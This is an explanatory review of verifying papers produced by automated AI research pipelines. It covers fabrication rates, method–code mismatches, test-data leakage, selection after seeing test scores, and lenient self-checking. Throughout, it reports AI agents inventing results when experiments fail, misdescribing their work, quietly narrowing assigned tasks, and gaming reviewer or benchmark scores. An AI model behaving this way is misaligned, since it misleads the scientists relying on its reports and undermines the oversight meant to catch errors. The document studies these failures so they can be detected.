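# Verifying the outputs of AI-driven scientific research

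## What automated research systems produce and what it means to check it

Automated research systems are programs that carry out a scientific study and write it up with little or no human help. Most of those built since 2024 run on language models, AI that produces text and code from written instructions. A person supplies a topic, a question or a dataset, and some hours later the system returns a formatted paper with figures, a results table and a bibliography, along with the code it wrote. An automated research pipeline is the series of steps that leads from the input to these outputs, each step using the output of the one before. Many pipelines do research on machine learning itself, because experiments in that field are programs the system can run.

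Verifying the output means checking whether evidence supports the paper's claims. This is a different task from producing the paper, and few early developers built a separate stage for it.

### From a topic to a finished paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners built The AI Scientist, a well-documented research pipeline. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. Suppose a user asks the pipeline to study image classifiers trained on photographs, some of which are mislabeled.

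The system starts by writing short proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards proposals that are too similar to published work. It archives each remaining idea with a title, the reasoning behind it and an experimental plan. In the invented project, the hypothesis might be that a classifier learns better if it skips the photographs on which it makes the largest errors in each round of training.

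A language model then turns the plan into a Python script, which the system runs. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the attempt as buggy, to repair later or abandon. If it works, the script saves its measurements to files, a second script plots them, and a model that can read images criticises the plots. The system repeats this many times in a branching search with four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations (which remove one component to see whether it mattered). After each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage starts from that attempt. Some attempts repeat an earlier one with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

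Each attempt leaves a script, a plan, a running time, measurements, plots and any error trace. The analysis step condenses these into notes and a handful of combined figures, which a language model uses in the drafting step to fill in a conference template. Up to 20 rounds of literature search supply the references, each with a written reason for citing it. The output is a text source file, a bibliography file and a PDF.

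In the last step, the Automated Reviewer, a language model, reviews the PDF using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five reviews and merges them into one verdict with scores and a decision to accept or reject. The whole run takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

Other papers divide the research process differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) lists six stages, and *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight because it includes replying to reviewers and making posters and videos. The hand-offs between stages are much the same.

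### Working forwards and working backwards

In forward generation, an automated research pipeline produces hypotheses, code, results and text, each from what came before, and ends with a finished paper. Backward verification takes one statement in that paper and traces it back through the artifacts until it reaches evidence that confirms or refutes the statement, or until it can be traced no further.

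If the paper on mislabelled photographs reports an accuracy of 91.2 per cent, a checker traces that figure back from the sentence to the table, then to the result file, the run that wrote the file, and the script, data and seed the run used. The recorded links between these form an evidence chain, and the origin of the value is its provenance.

A result can be traced back only as far as the surviving files allow. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record of 24 runnable research systems and found that 83 per cent had released code, while 38 per cent had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, an outsider can see which program might have produced a reported figure such as 91.2 and can try running it again, but cannot tell which run produced it.

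### What is easily mistaken for verification

Developers nearly always offer some evidence that their system's papers are good. Much of it concerns something other than whether the claims have support.

The Automated Reviewer scores a paper from its PDF alone, without opening any scripts or result files. Yamada and colleagues validated it against real accept and reject decisions at ICLR, another leading conference. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent. Human reviewers had the same balanced accuracy in a comparable experiment. The Automated Reviewer also accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Its score therefore matches a conference committee's decisions about as well as a second committee's would. That is a real achievement,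 but the score is little evidence of whether a paper's numbers came from actual runs. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, use the same reviewer for Sakana AI's newest system and treat its score only as a proxy for perceived quality.

The score is even less informative when a system revises its papers to raise it. ScientistTwo, a Google system, sends each draft to a simulated reviewer, runs extra experiments to address the criticism, and rewrites until the score is high enough or it reaches the limit on rounds. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a second round on 49 papers, acceptances by the reviewer inside the loop rose from 39 to 46, while acceptances by an outside reviewer not used in the system's development went from 36 to 34. In the same team's separate audit of papers against their code, the described method matched the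 code in 39 of 50 papers before a dedicated repair step.

A model can often improve its draft by rereading it, but Ding and colleagues point out that self-criticism alone does not guarantee an independent check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a test of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and choose their next action. One agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script listed them at only one setting. The agent then based its completeness check on the script's list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 agent work sessions by hand and found some form of lenient self-checking in 58.

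A benchmark is a fixed task with automatic scoring. A high score is good evidence that the submitted program does well under that scoring, but it doesn't show that the paper describes the same program, that the figure for the rival method is right, or that the program earned its score without exploiting a weakness in the scoring code. A good review of the paper doesn't add much independent support. Across 70 research runs, Lange and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between a program's final performance and its paper's review score, so a developer who cites both is citing partly overlapping evidence.

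### Four kinds of claim

A whole paper is too large to check at once, so the practical unit to check is the claim, a single checkable statement. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into four types according to the evidence each one needs. The examples below come from the invented photograph project.

| Type of claim | Invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
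| Citation | "Smith (2021) found that 8 per cent of labels in public photograph collections are wrong." | The work exists in a scholarly database, and its content agrees with the description |
| Numerical | "The skipping rule reaches 91.2 per cent accuracy on the test photographs." | A recorded output, such as a log entry, with this value for this method and this test |
| Methodological | "Each round of training skips the tenth of the photographs with the largest errors." | The code that does this |
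| Conclusion | "The skipping rule copes better with wrong labels than standard training does." | Supporting numerical or methodological claims, and sound reasoning from them |

The types go wrong in different ways. A citation can point to a real paper that does not contain the cited claim. A number can be fabricated, meaning that no run produced it, or misattributed, meaning that it is a real value attached to the wrong run or measure. Misattribution is harder to catch because a pipeline that has made dozens of attempts has dozens of accuracy figures on file, and 91.2 may well be the result of a different experiment. Finding the number in the logs is therefore not enough to verify it.

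Checking methodological claims requires some tolerance, since every methods section leaves things out. A check of method–code alignment determines whether the code carries out the method in the text or a materially different one.

Faults in the underlying work carry over into the conclusions, which can also introduce new ones. When Lange and colleagues used their system to help write a conference paper, it wrote in its draft that one training method significantly exceeded another. The results showed comparable performance for the two methods, and the human researchers changed the wording to "on par with".

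Meng and colleagues do not present the list as complete. It leaves out qualitative observations and theoretical properties, which are harder to check automatically. A check also does not always end in a yes or no. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) sorts audited records into supported, drifted and unverifiable, and counts the last two together in its headline failure rate. That seems right, because a paper gives no reason to believe a claim that nobody can trace, even though the claim may be true.

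### Three questions a check may answer

Checking whether a paper is right means asking whether the report matches the work, whether the work was done properly, and whether the finding is true. These are separate questions, so even a claim with a perfect evidence chain can be false.

If the log does record 91.2 per cent for the right method and the right test, the report matches the work. But if some of the test photographs got into the training set, the work was flawed, and the figure is a poor measure of how the classifier handles photographs it has never seen. Even if the data were clean and the code correct, the skipping rule may have won by luck on three seeds, or it may win only on these photographs.

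A correct claim can also rest on flawed evidence. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) give the example of the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who in 1924 claimed to have confirmed the gravitational redshift predicted by general relativity. The prediction was correct, but Adams's measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein for decades.

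Much confusion in this literature comes from using "verification" for several different questions. Cornelio and colleagues define it as validating a hypothesis against scientific theory or data, which concerns the truth of the finding. For Meng and colleagues, a claim is verifiable if it can be traced back to recorded evidence, which mainly concerns whether the report matches the work. Lee and colleagues grade papers on integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity is mostly about whether the report matches the work, though it also covers misconduct such as tuning a method on the test data. Completeness requires that the files needed for grading are present, and sufficiency requires that the study meets a standard set by a scientist in the field. A paper could in principle satisfy all three conditions and still report a false finding.

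### How the check came apart from the search

Earlier attempts to automate science mostly avoided the problem of verification, because the machinery that searched for results also tested them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts its history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and BACON, which rediscovered known laws by finding equations to fit numerical data. Both programs worked on data that people gave them.

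Adam, the first "Robot Scientist", studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. According to King, who helped build it, Adam represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Its successor, Eve, applied a similar loop to the early stages of drug discovery. The robots kept machine-readable records of hypotheses and their provenance, so a later reader could audit each claim.

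Automated machine-learning search used a simpler check. Programs such as Auto-WEKA (2013) try many learning algorithms and settings and keep whichever scores best on a fixed measure. Ding and colleagues observe that in both traditions the goal of the search and the means of checking it usually came together. This limited the systems to narrow tasks. Auto-WEKA, for example, did not write papers, so it could not invent references or misdescribe its method.

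Language models removed the restriction and the check that came with it. According to Tie and colleagues, developers automated single stages of research in 2022 and 2023, such as writing data-analysis code or laboratory protocols. In August 2024, the first version of The AI Scientist joined these stages and popularized the loop from idea to paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The AI Scientist* that the system produced complete machine-learning papers for less than 15 dollars each, starting from a small working program that a human had written. Software automatically copied the bibliography entries for retrieved papers into the text. To guard against invented results, the developers instructed the model to use only real ones when drafting.

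In 2025 the team submitted three papers by a later version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. One scored above the average acceptance threshold at the workshop, which accepted 70 per cent of submissions. No human altered the papers, but people chose which ones to send, and one of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. So they had already done part of the backward verification by hand before the human referees saw the work.

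### Where such systems stand in late 2026

Automated research systems can now produce papers in large numbers and perform well on well-defined problems. Kong and colleagues cite a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Nam and colleagues gave ScientistTwo 107 problems from papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and it improved on the published human result in 86.

AI agents do much worse on open problems. Lee and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine leading AI agents each attempted 15 of these follow-ups. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and most failed on integrity. One missed condition was enough to fail a paper, but this strict grading does not explain the whole gap from ScientistTwo's results. ScientistTwo had a published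 method to beat and a metric that showed whether it had succeeded. About half of the follow-ups were exploratory, with no single measure to improve, and the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Some systems, including ScientistOne, now have checking built into the pipeline. In Sakana AI's latest system, the writing agent must map each claim to its source, and a separate agent with a read-only copy of the files looks for numbers and conclusions that go beyond the data. Lange and colleagues used a development version of that system to produce a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. Before submitting it, they checked the code against the hypotheses, the tables against the code and every reference by hand. They removed several citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to and added a missing citation to the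 original work on the method under study.

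## What the papers contain when nothing separate checks them

Reported failure rates for machine-written papers range from 0.4 per cent of one system's numerical claims to all 135 papers in one set. Some of this variation reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from what each study counted as a failure and how much of the underlying work the checkers could see.

### Fifteen problems with the standard set in advance

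Grading an answer to an open research question is hard because there is no known answer to compare it with. The follow-up studies that Lee and colleagues assigned to their nine agents avoid this difficulty because scientists set both the question and the standard for judging answers beforehand. Ten scientists supplied the 15 problems, which can be worked on entirely by computer and come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a more efficient way to train models of the forces between atoms without making the models worse.

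For each problem, a language model drafted a task description and a rubric, a list of questions for grading the agent's paper. The scientists made 112 edits to these drafts. Each agent then received the description, the original paper, and that paper's code and data. The description stated every condition in the rubric, including rules of conduct such as the requirement that each number in the agent's paper trace to an entry in the logs, so no agent failed because of a hidden requirement. The agents had no deadline and could search the web, and for six of the problems they had eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it judge whether its submission was complete, for up to five rounds.

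Each agent submitted a paper with its code and logs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, graded every submission four times, and an item on the rubric passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. The items are grouped into three gates (integrity, completeness and sufficiency), and a submission fails a gate if it fails any item in it. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, 134 on completeness and all 135 on sufficiency.

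| Agent | Integrity items passed (%) | Completeness and sufficiency items passed (%) | Papers passing the integrity gate, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 |
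| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, only 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's 15 papers passed, although the agent passed nine integrity items in ten. Lee and colleagues therefore also report results under a looser rule, which requires a paper to pass 90 per cent of the items. Under this rule, 13 papers by GPT-6 Astra pass on integrity, as do 9 each by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still have no passing papers, so a single missed item per paper does not explain their failures.

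GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than the table suggests, because the same model judged the papers and may be more lenient towards work like its own. It still passed none of its own papers on sufficiency.

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping categories. Most of the affected papers rest on some real work but describe it wrongly. In 90 submissions the paper and the code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. The judge also found 23 cases of agents using test data during development, 21 of misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 of wrong figures for the rival method. Only two submissions presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

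In 128 submissions, the required files or records were incomplete or otherwise inadequate. Typical gaps were a plan dated before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed, which an outsider would need to trace a result. The judge recorded a missed scientific target in only 83 submissions. The other 52 had no such miss recorded and failed mostly on method, analysis or records.

### What happens when the experiment will not run

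In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned the descriptions of workshops at leading machine-learning conferences into 201 research tasks. They used all 201 to test ideas and proposals, and ten to test experiments, which they gave to Claude Code, a programming agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiment. Other papers now cite this as a fabrication rate of 80 per cent, but it is based on only ten runs of one agent from early 2025.

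Chen and colleagues read the execution logs to find out why. Typically a script had crashed or a piece of software was missing. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent wrote code that generated plausible numbers, even when instructed not to fabricate results. Sometimes a careful reader could detect the fabrication from the paper alone. One human reviewer noticed that a method choosing at random scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

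The finished papers still read well. The team ran whole projects from idea to paper with three different models, and two language-model judges gave the papers average scores above 7 out of 10 for clarity but between 3.4 and 4.1 for soundness.

The team also used the same ten tasks to compare two complete pipelines, its own MLR-Agent and Sakana AI's 2025 system, The AI Scientist-v2. Language models flagged suspected errors and people confirmed them. Each pipeline produced invented results in more than half of the tasks, and in more than half its paper described methods that were missing from the code. Nearly all of The AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited works that do not exist.

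Ten tasks give a rough idea of frequency at best. In *FABSCORE*, an overlapping team, Chen, Zhao and colleagues, later built a tool that checks papers number by number and applied it to 144 papers with code. A coding agent lists every numerical result and figure label in a paper, looks for contradictions in the code and logs, and runs the code where reading is not enough. Of the 6,978 claims it extracted, it verified half, could not settle 29 per cent and labelled 21 per cent as fabricated.

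In this study, a claim counts as fabricated whenever the data, procedure or result in the text differs from what the code uses, does or produces, so the label covers wrongly implemented formulas as well as invented results. A narrower count, limited to invention, comes to roughly 590 claims, or 8 per cent of the total. These claims rested on simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of an experiment, or on mock data in place of the real data the paper named. In one paper, the "success rate" of a method was a random number drawn around 0.85. The narrower count is approximate because a language model classified the causes of the mismatches.

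The tool's reports of fabrication are rarely wrong. Six researchers examined the 144 fabrications it had reported in a sample of 30 papers and confirmed 142. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications it had missed, because doing that by hand takes too long, so the true rate may be higher than 21 per cent.

The average also hides very large differences between sources:

- FARS, an automated pipeline from 2026, had the lowest rate, at 0.4 per cent of claims. Three of its 30 sampled papers contained a fabrication. One reported a gain of about 10 percentage points where the stored result was 2.2.
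- The original AI Scientist had a rate just under 14 per cent.
- For MLR-Agent the rate was above 50 per cent.
- The other 54 papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author. People had worked on these papers as well, and 38 of the 54 still contained at least one fabrication.

At that conference, 59 per cent of accepted papers contained fabrications, compared with 81 per cent of rejected ones. This difference is weaker evidence for the reviewers' judgement than it looks, because fabrications are hard to prove in papers whose claims can't be checked. The tool could verify only 20 per cent of the claims in the accepted papers and could not settle 69 per cent, mainly for lack of adequate code.

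The conference's AI reviewers, whose reports are public, raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims the tool found, or 14 per cent. Most of the reviews that caught a fabricated claim did so through a contradiction within the paper's own text, and hardly any did so by comparing the text with the code.

### Flaws that a finished paper hides

A paper can describe its code accurately and still mislead if it omits a flawed choice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such flaws in The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source pipeline. They invented a task because a language model may already have seen any real dataset during its training. In this task, a program receives a row of coloured shapes and must accept or reject the row according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape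 is red".

Luo and colleagues began with the choice of test datasets, or benchmarks. A researcher usually picks a few from many, and picking easy ones makes any method look good. They gave the systems a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. The list showed the best score so far on each dataset. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty, taking the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured datasets with high scores. It made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers left the scores out.

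The second test was for data leakage, the use of test data during training. The researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so a program that had not trained on the test data should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores above these limits in 5 of 20 runs, including three perfect scores. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and the papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory also substituted data without disclosing it in 2 of its 20 runs.

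The third test examined whether the systems cherry-pick the metrics they use to report success. The researchers supplied two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled part of the test data so that one measure came out worse, and checked whether the systems would report only the better one. They found no sign of this, though the choice of metrics was careless. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had made up.

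The most serious flaw was choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test scores. A test score is a fair estimate of performance only if it played no part in that choice. If a system tries many methods and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. To see whether the two systems do this, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order on training data, validation data (set aside for choosing between versions) and test data. They recorded which experiment the system's selection step chose, then reversed the order of the test scores, left everything else unchanged and ran the step again.

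If the selection step had ignored test scores, reversing them would not have changed its choices. With the original scores, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 82 per cent of the time and never picked the worst. After the reversal, it picked the best only 31.5 per cent of the time and the worst, which now had the highest test score, 49 per cent of the time. Agent Laboratory picked the best experiment 78.5 per cent of the time before the reversal and 43.5 per cent after. A reader of the resulting paper would see one experiment with a good score and nothing about the other four.

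Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a yes-or-no answer on each project. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone (%) | Accuracy with paper, logs and code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5 | 72.5 |
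| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the auditor still missed 22 per cent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. The researchers planted the leakage and metric flaws by hand because these were rare or absent in the systems' own output. For leakage, they edited the code and altered the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the figures for these two types may somewhat overstate how well the auditor detects them.

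### Accurate reports of weak research

Some agents report their work accurately and still produce poor papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter.

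The researchers also reviewed the code and the raw record of the agents' model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments behind either final draft. The agents had started with attractive claims but dropped them when tests went badly, and supplied code to reproduce every result.

The papers went wrong in the step from results to conclusions. In one project, the agent had to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. A few candidate signals from inside the model failed, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". In the other project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, using a handful of character traits that seemed hand-picked. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The agents' own AI reviewers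 had raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of these failings.

Claude Opus 4.8 also took part in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, where all 15 of its papers failed on integrity. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked only for data or experiments that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to support a more compelling conclusion, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any material mismatch with its code, whatever the motive. The working arrangements also differed. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent had instructions to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught all five cases in which they invented or misrepresented results. Two papers are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

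*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) follows four projects from the initial idea and describes where each one broke down. The projects used six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, with Claude Code for programming and writing. Three of the four never became papers.

The first was about cooperation with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding agent produced what it called a skeleton of the plan and kept reinstalling an abandoned software library after people had told it to use another. The second was meant to combine a model of an unpredictable environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. Training completed less than 1 per cent of the steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard technique. The test environment was also so easy that the new method and its rival both got perfect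 scores, which made the comparison uninformative. In the third, the plan called for training on fixed recordings, although the underlying method needs to interact with its environment as it learns.

The fourth project succeeded with a negative result, showing that a plausible way to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) fails on better-aligned models. Agents4Science accepted the paper, one of 48 chosen from 254 valid submissions, and it passed the conference's code audit. At one stage, however, the output was degenerate, and the agents did not detect this until a person stepped in. People also edited the draft twice, the second time to tone down its claims. Without human correction, the writing agents tended to call their work the first ever in its field.

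In most of the failed experiments, a person decided to stop. Without a person to stop it, the second project might have produced a paper about tree search whose code contained no tree search, although the pipeline's evaluation agent did note that the method's name no longer fitted.

Even a sound and accurate report may contain little that is new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI agents to problems in improving AI systems, taking the best of three attempts for each pairing of model and task. Only three (1.2 per cent) still counted as novel after people reviewed the labels. Most combined established techniques. When agents did depart from standard practice, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to develop a new method that held up.

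### Which failures recur and which belong to one system

Every large-scale comparison of papers with their code has found mismatches between the method described and the method implemented. This is the most common integrity failure in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues and the most common kind of fabrication in the 144 papers that Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked. Trehan and Chopra saw the code depart from the plan in three of their four projects. The models came from several companies and the subjects ranged from plasma physics to card games, so the problem is not limited to one product. In cases with sufficiently detailed logs, the sequence of events is similar. The planned experiment crashes or takes too long, the agent substitutes something easier, and the text keeps the original description unless someone intervenes. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception, since a judge found this fault in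 none of its 15 papers, but the judge was also GPT-6 Astra.

Agents of different makes also tend not to start over. Both main agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, despite repeated rejections from their own reviewers. Similarly, in about half of the work sessions that Lee and colleagues read, the agent noted a shortfall and moved on.

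Misuse of test data is common too. Lee and colleagues found at least one case for each of their nine agents. In the two pipelines that Luo and colleagues tested, the misuse results from a design decision to give the step that picks the best experiment access to the test scores. A developer could remove that fault by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

Several other failures were specific to one or a few systems. Agent Laboratory tended to choose the first benchmarks on a list, and only The AI Scientist-v2 tended to choose easy ones. Non-existent references were a much bigger problem for MLR-Agent than for The AI Scientist-v2, which Chen, Xiong and colleagues attributed to MLR-Agent's literature search tool. Of the 15 submissions that misreported a rival method's results, 12 came from the three agents whose models anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). The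 original AI Scientist never presented mock data as real, probably because people had supplied it with fixed datasets and a code template.

Newer systems tend to do better, but not reliably. FARS, the most recent pipeline in the sample of 144 papers, had by far the lowest fabrication rate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stronger model and a division of labour among several agents may explain this, but they did not know which model FARS uses. Claude Opus 5, however, passed fewer integrity items than the older Claude Opus 4.8.

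## The argument for a separate checking stage, and the objections to it

Agents often review faulty papers before submitting them. Lee and colleagues had their agents reassess each submission, and most of the papers still failed on integrity. There are four main reasons to add a separate checking stage: errors pass from one step of a pipeline to the next, selection favours results that look good, systems tend to miss their own errors, and generating a paper now takes less effort than checking one. These reasons differ in strength and call for different kinds of check.

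### Errors that pass from step to step

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected error spoils the paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of a sound paper is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If a check after each step caught and repaired half of the errors, each step would be right 97.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of a sound paper would rise to 0.975^10, or about 78 per cent.

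Some real errors do no harm, and others are found immediately because the next script crashes. Errors also cluster. A model that gets a method wrong while planning may get it wrong again while coding and writing, so a few papers contain several errors and more of the others contain none. Clustering therefore makes the 60 per cent figure too pessimistic, but it also makes the bad papers harder to spot, because the plan, the code and the text are consistent with each other.

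Small early mistakes can have large effects. Cornelio and colleagues give an example from chemistry, where miscalculated ratios of ingredients led to widely cited reports of new catalysts. Other chemists could not reproduce the results, and the papers were retracted.

One objection is that the extra stage will become unnecessary as models make fewer errors. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a ten-step project produces a sound paper about 90 per cent of the time, which is better than the weaker pipeline managed with its checks. But people tend to use better tools for longer projects, and at the same accuracy per step, the figure for a 50-step project is back to about 61 per cent. Even when 90 papers in every hundred are sound, the user doesn't know which ten are flawed.

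Cornelio and colleagues reply more specifically that developers commonly train recent models by rewarding them when their final answer matches a known correct one. This leaves the intermediate steps unchecked, and models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In research there is usually no known answer to compare with, so the reader has to rely on the steps.

### Results that look good by luck

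A paper can mislead even when every step in the pipeline works. Suppose a pipeline tries ten changes to a method, none of which has any effect, so each measured gain is random noise with an average of zero. The best of the ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above zero on average. If the standard deviation is half a percentage point, the pipeline will typically report a gain of about 0.77 points for a change that does nothing. With a hundred attempts, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, a reported gain of about 1.25 points.

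Tracing the reported score back to its source would not reveal that it was chosen as the best of ten runs, because the log contains the score, the right script produced it, and the table copies it correctly. The paper may not mention the other nine runs. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of selection in both pipelines they tested.

Better models don't remove this effect and may increase it, since a faster system can make more attempts. New evidence removes it. If someone reruns the winning change with new random seeds on data that wasn't used to choose it, its expected gain falls back to zero.

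Selection can also undermine the check, because a pipeline that keeps revising and resubmitting a false report may eventually get it passed. If a checker passes 10 per cent of false reports and the pipeline can submit each report up to ten times, a false report will get through about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10), assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, but resubmission plausibly still raises the pass rate. ScientistTwo's revisions, for example, satisfied its own simulated reviewer but not an outside one. A developer can reduce the problem by capping the number of attempts or by reserving a second check that the pipeline can use only once.

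### Systems that check their own work

The best evidence on self-checking comes from 64 randomly drawn work sessions, covering all nine agents, that Lee and colleagues read by hand. They looked for behaviour that might explain why the papers fell short. In 58 sessions, the agent checked its work leniently, either taking a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but only noted the shortfall or continued with a poorer solution instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the assigned work without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the aim.

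In one of these sessions, Claude Fable 5 wrote the completeness check that failed to detect four missing runs. The agent had built the check from its launch script's list of runs, so it could detect a run that crashed but not one that was missing from the list. The agent kept relying on the check in later reviews. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs without requiring a better model.

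In another session, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the standard one when trained on 80 per cent of the data but lost to it when trained on all of it. After much more work, the agent acknowledged that the method had also missed its target for data efficiency and did worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these results and confirmed that the experimental records were complete. Reporting the failures was more honest than hiding them, but the agent had checked something easier than what the scientist had asked, which was whether the method worked.

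The audit has limits. Lee and colleagues say they sampled from 105 submissions, although the benchmark has 135. All 135 fell short, so they had no successful papers to compare with and couldn't tell how much of the failure came from lenient checking. They also didn't read the work sessions of human scientists, some of whom surely do the same things.

Giving an agent more time does not seem to help. Lee and colleagues compared each agent's papers on different problems and found that those that took longer did not pass more items. The rank correlation between running time and integrity was −0.02, which is close to zero. Harder problems may take longer, which could hide some benefit, but the result does not support the idea that an agent will find its own errors if given more time.

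### What makes a check separate

How useful a check is depends on how much more often it passes true reports than false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies this. Suppose a pipeline tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It reports a positive result for 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. That gives 80 true reports and 180 false ones, so only 31 per cent of its reports are true.

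The table adds different checks to this invented pipeline.

| Check | True reports passed, of 80 | False reports passed, of 180 | Share of passed reports that are true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 180 | 31 |
| Passes 80% of true and 10% of false reports | 64 | 18 | 78 |
| Passes 80% of true and 80% of false reports | 64 | 144 | 31 |
| Passes 80% of true reports, 10% of half the false ones and 80% of the other half | 64 | 81 | 44 |

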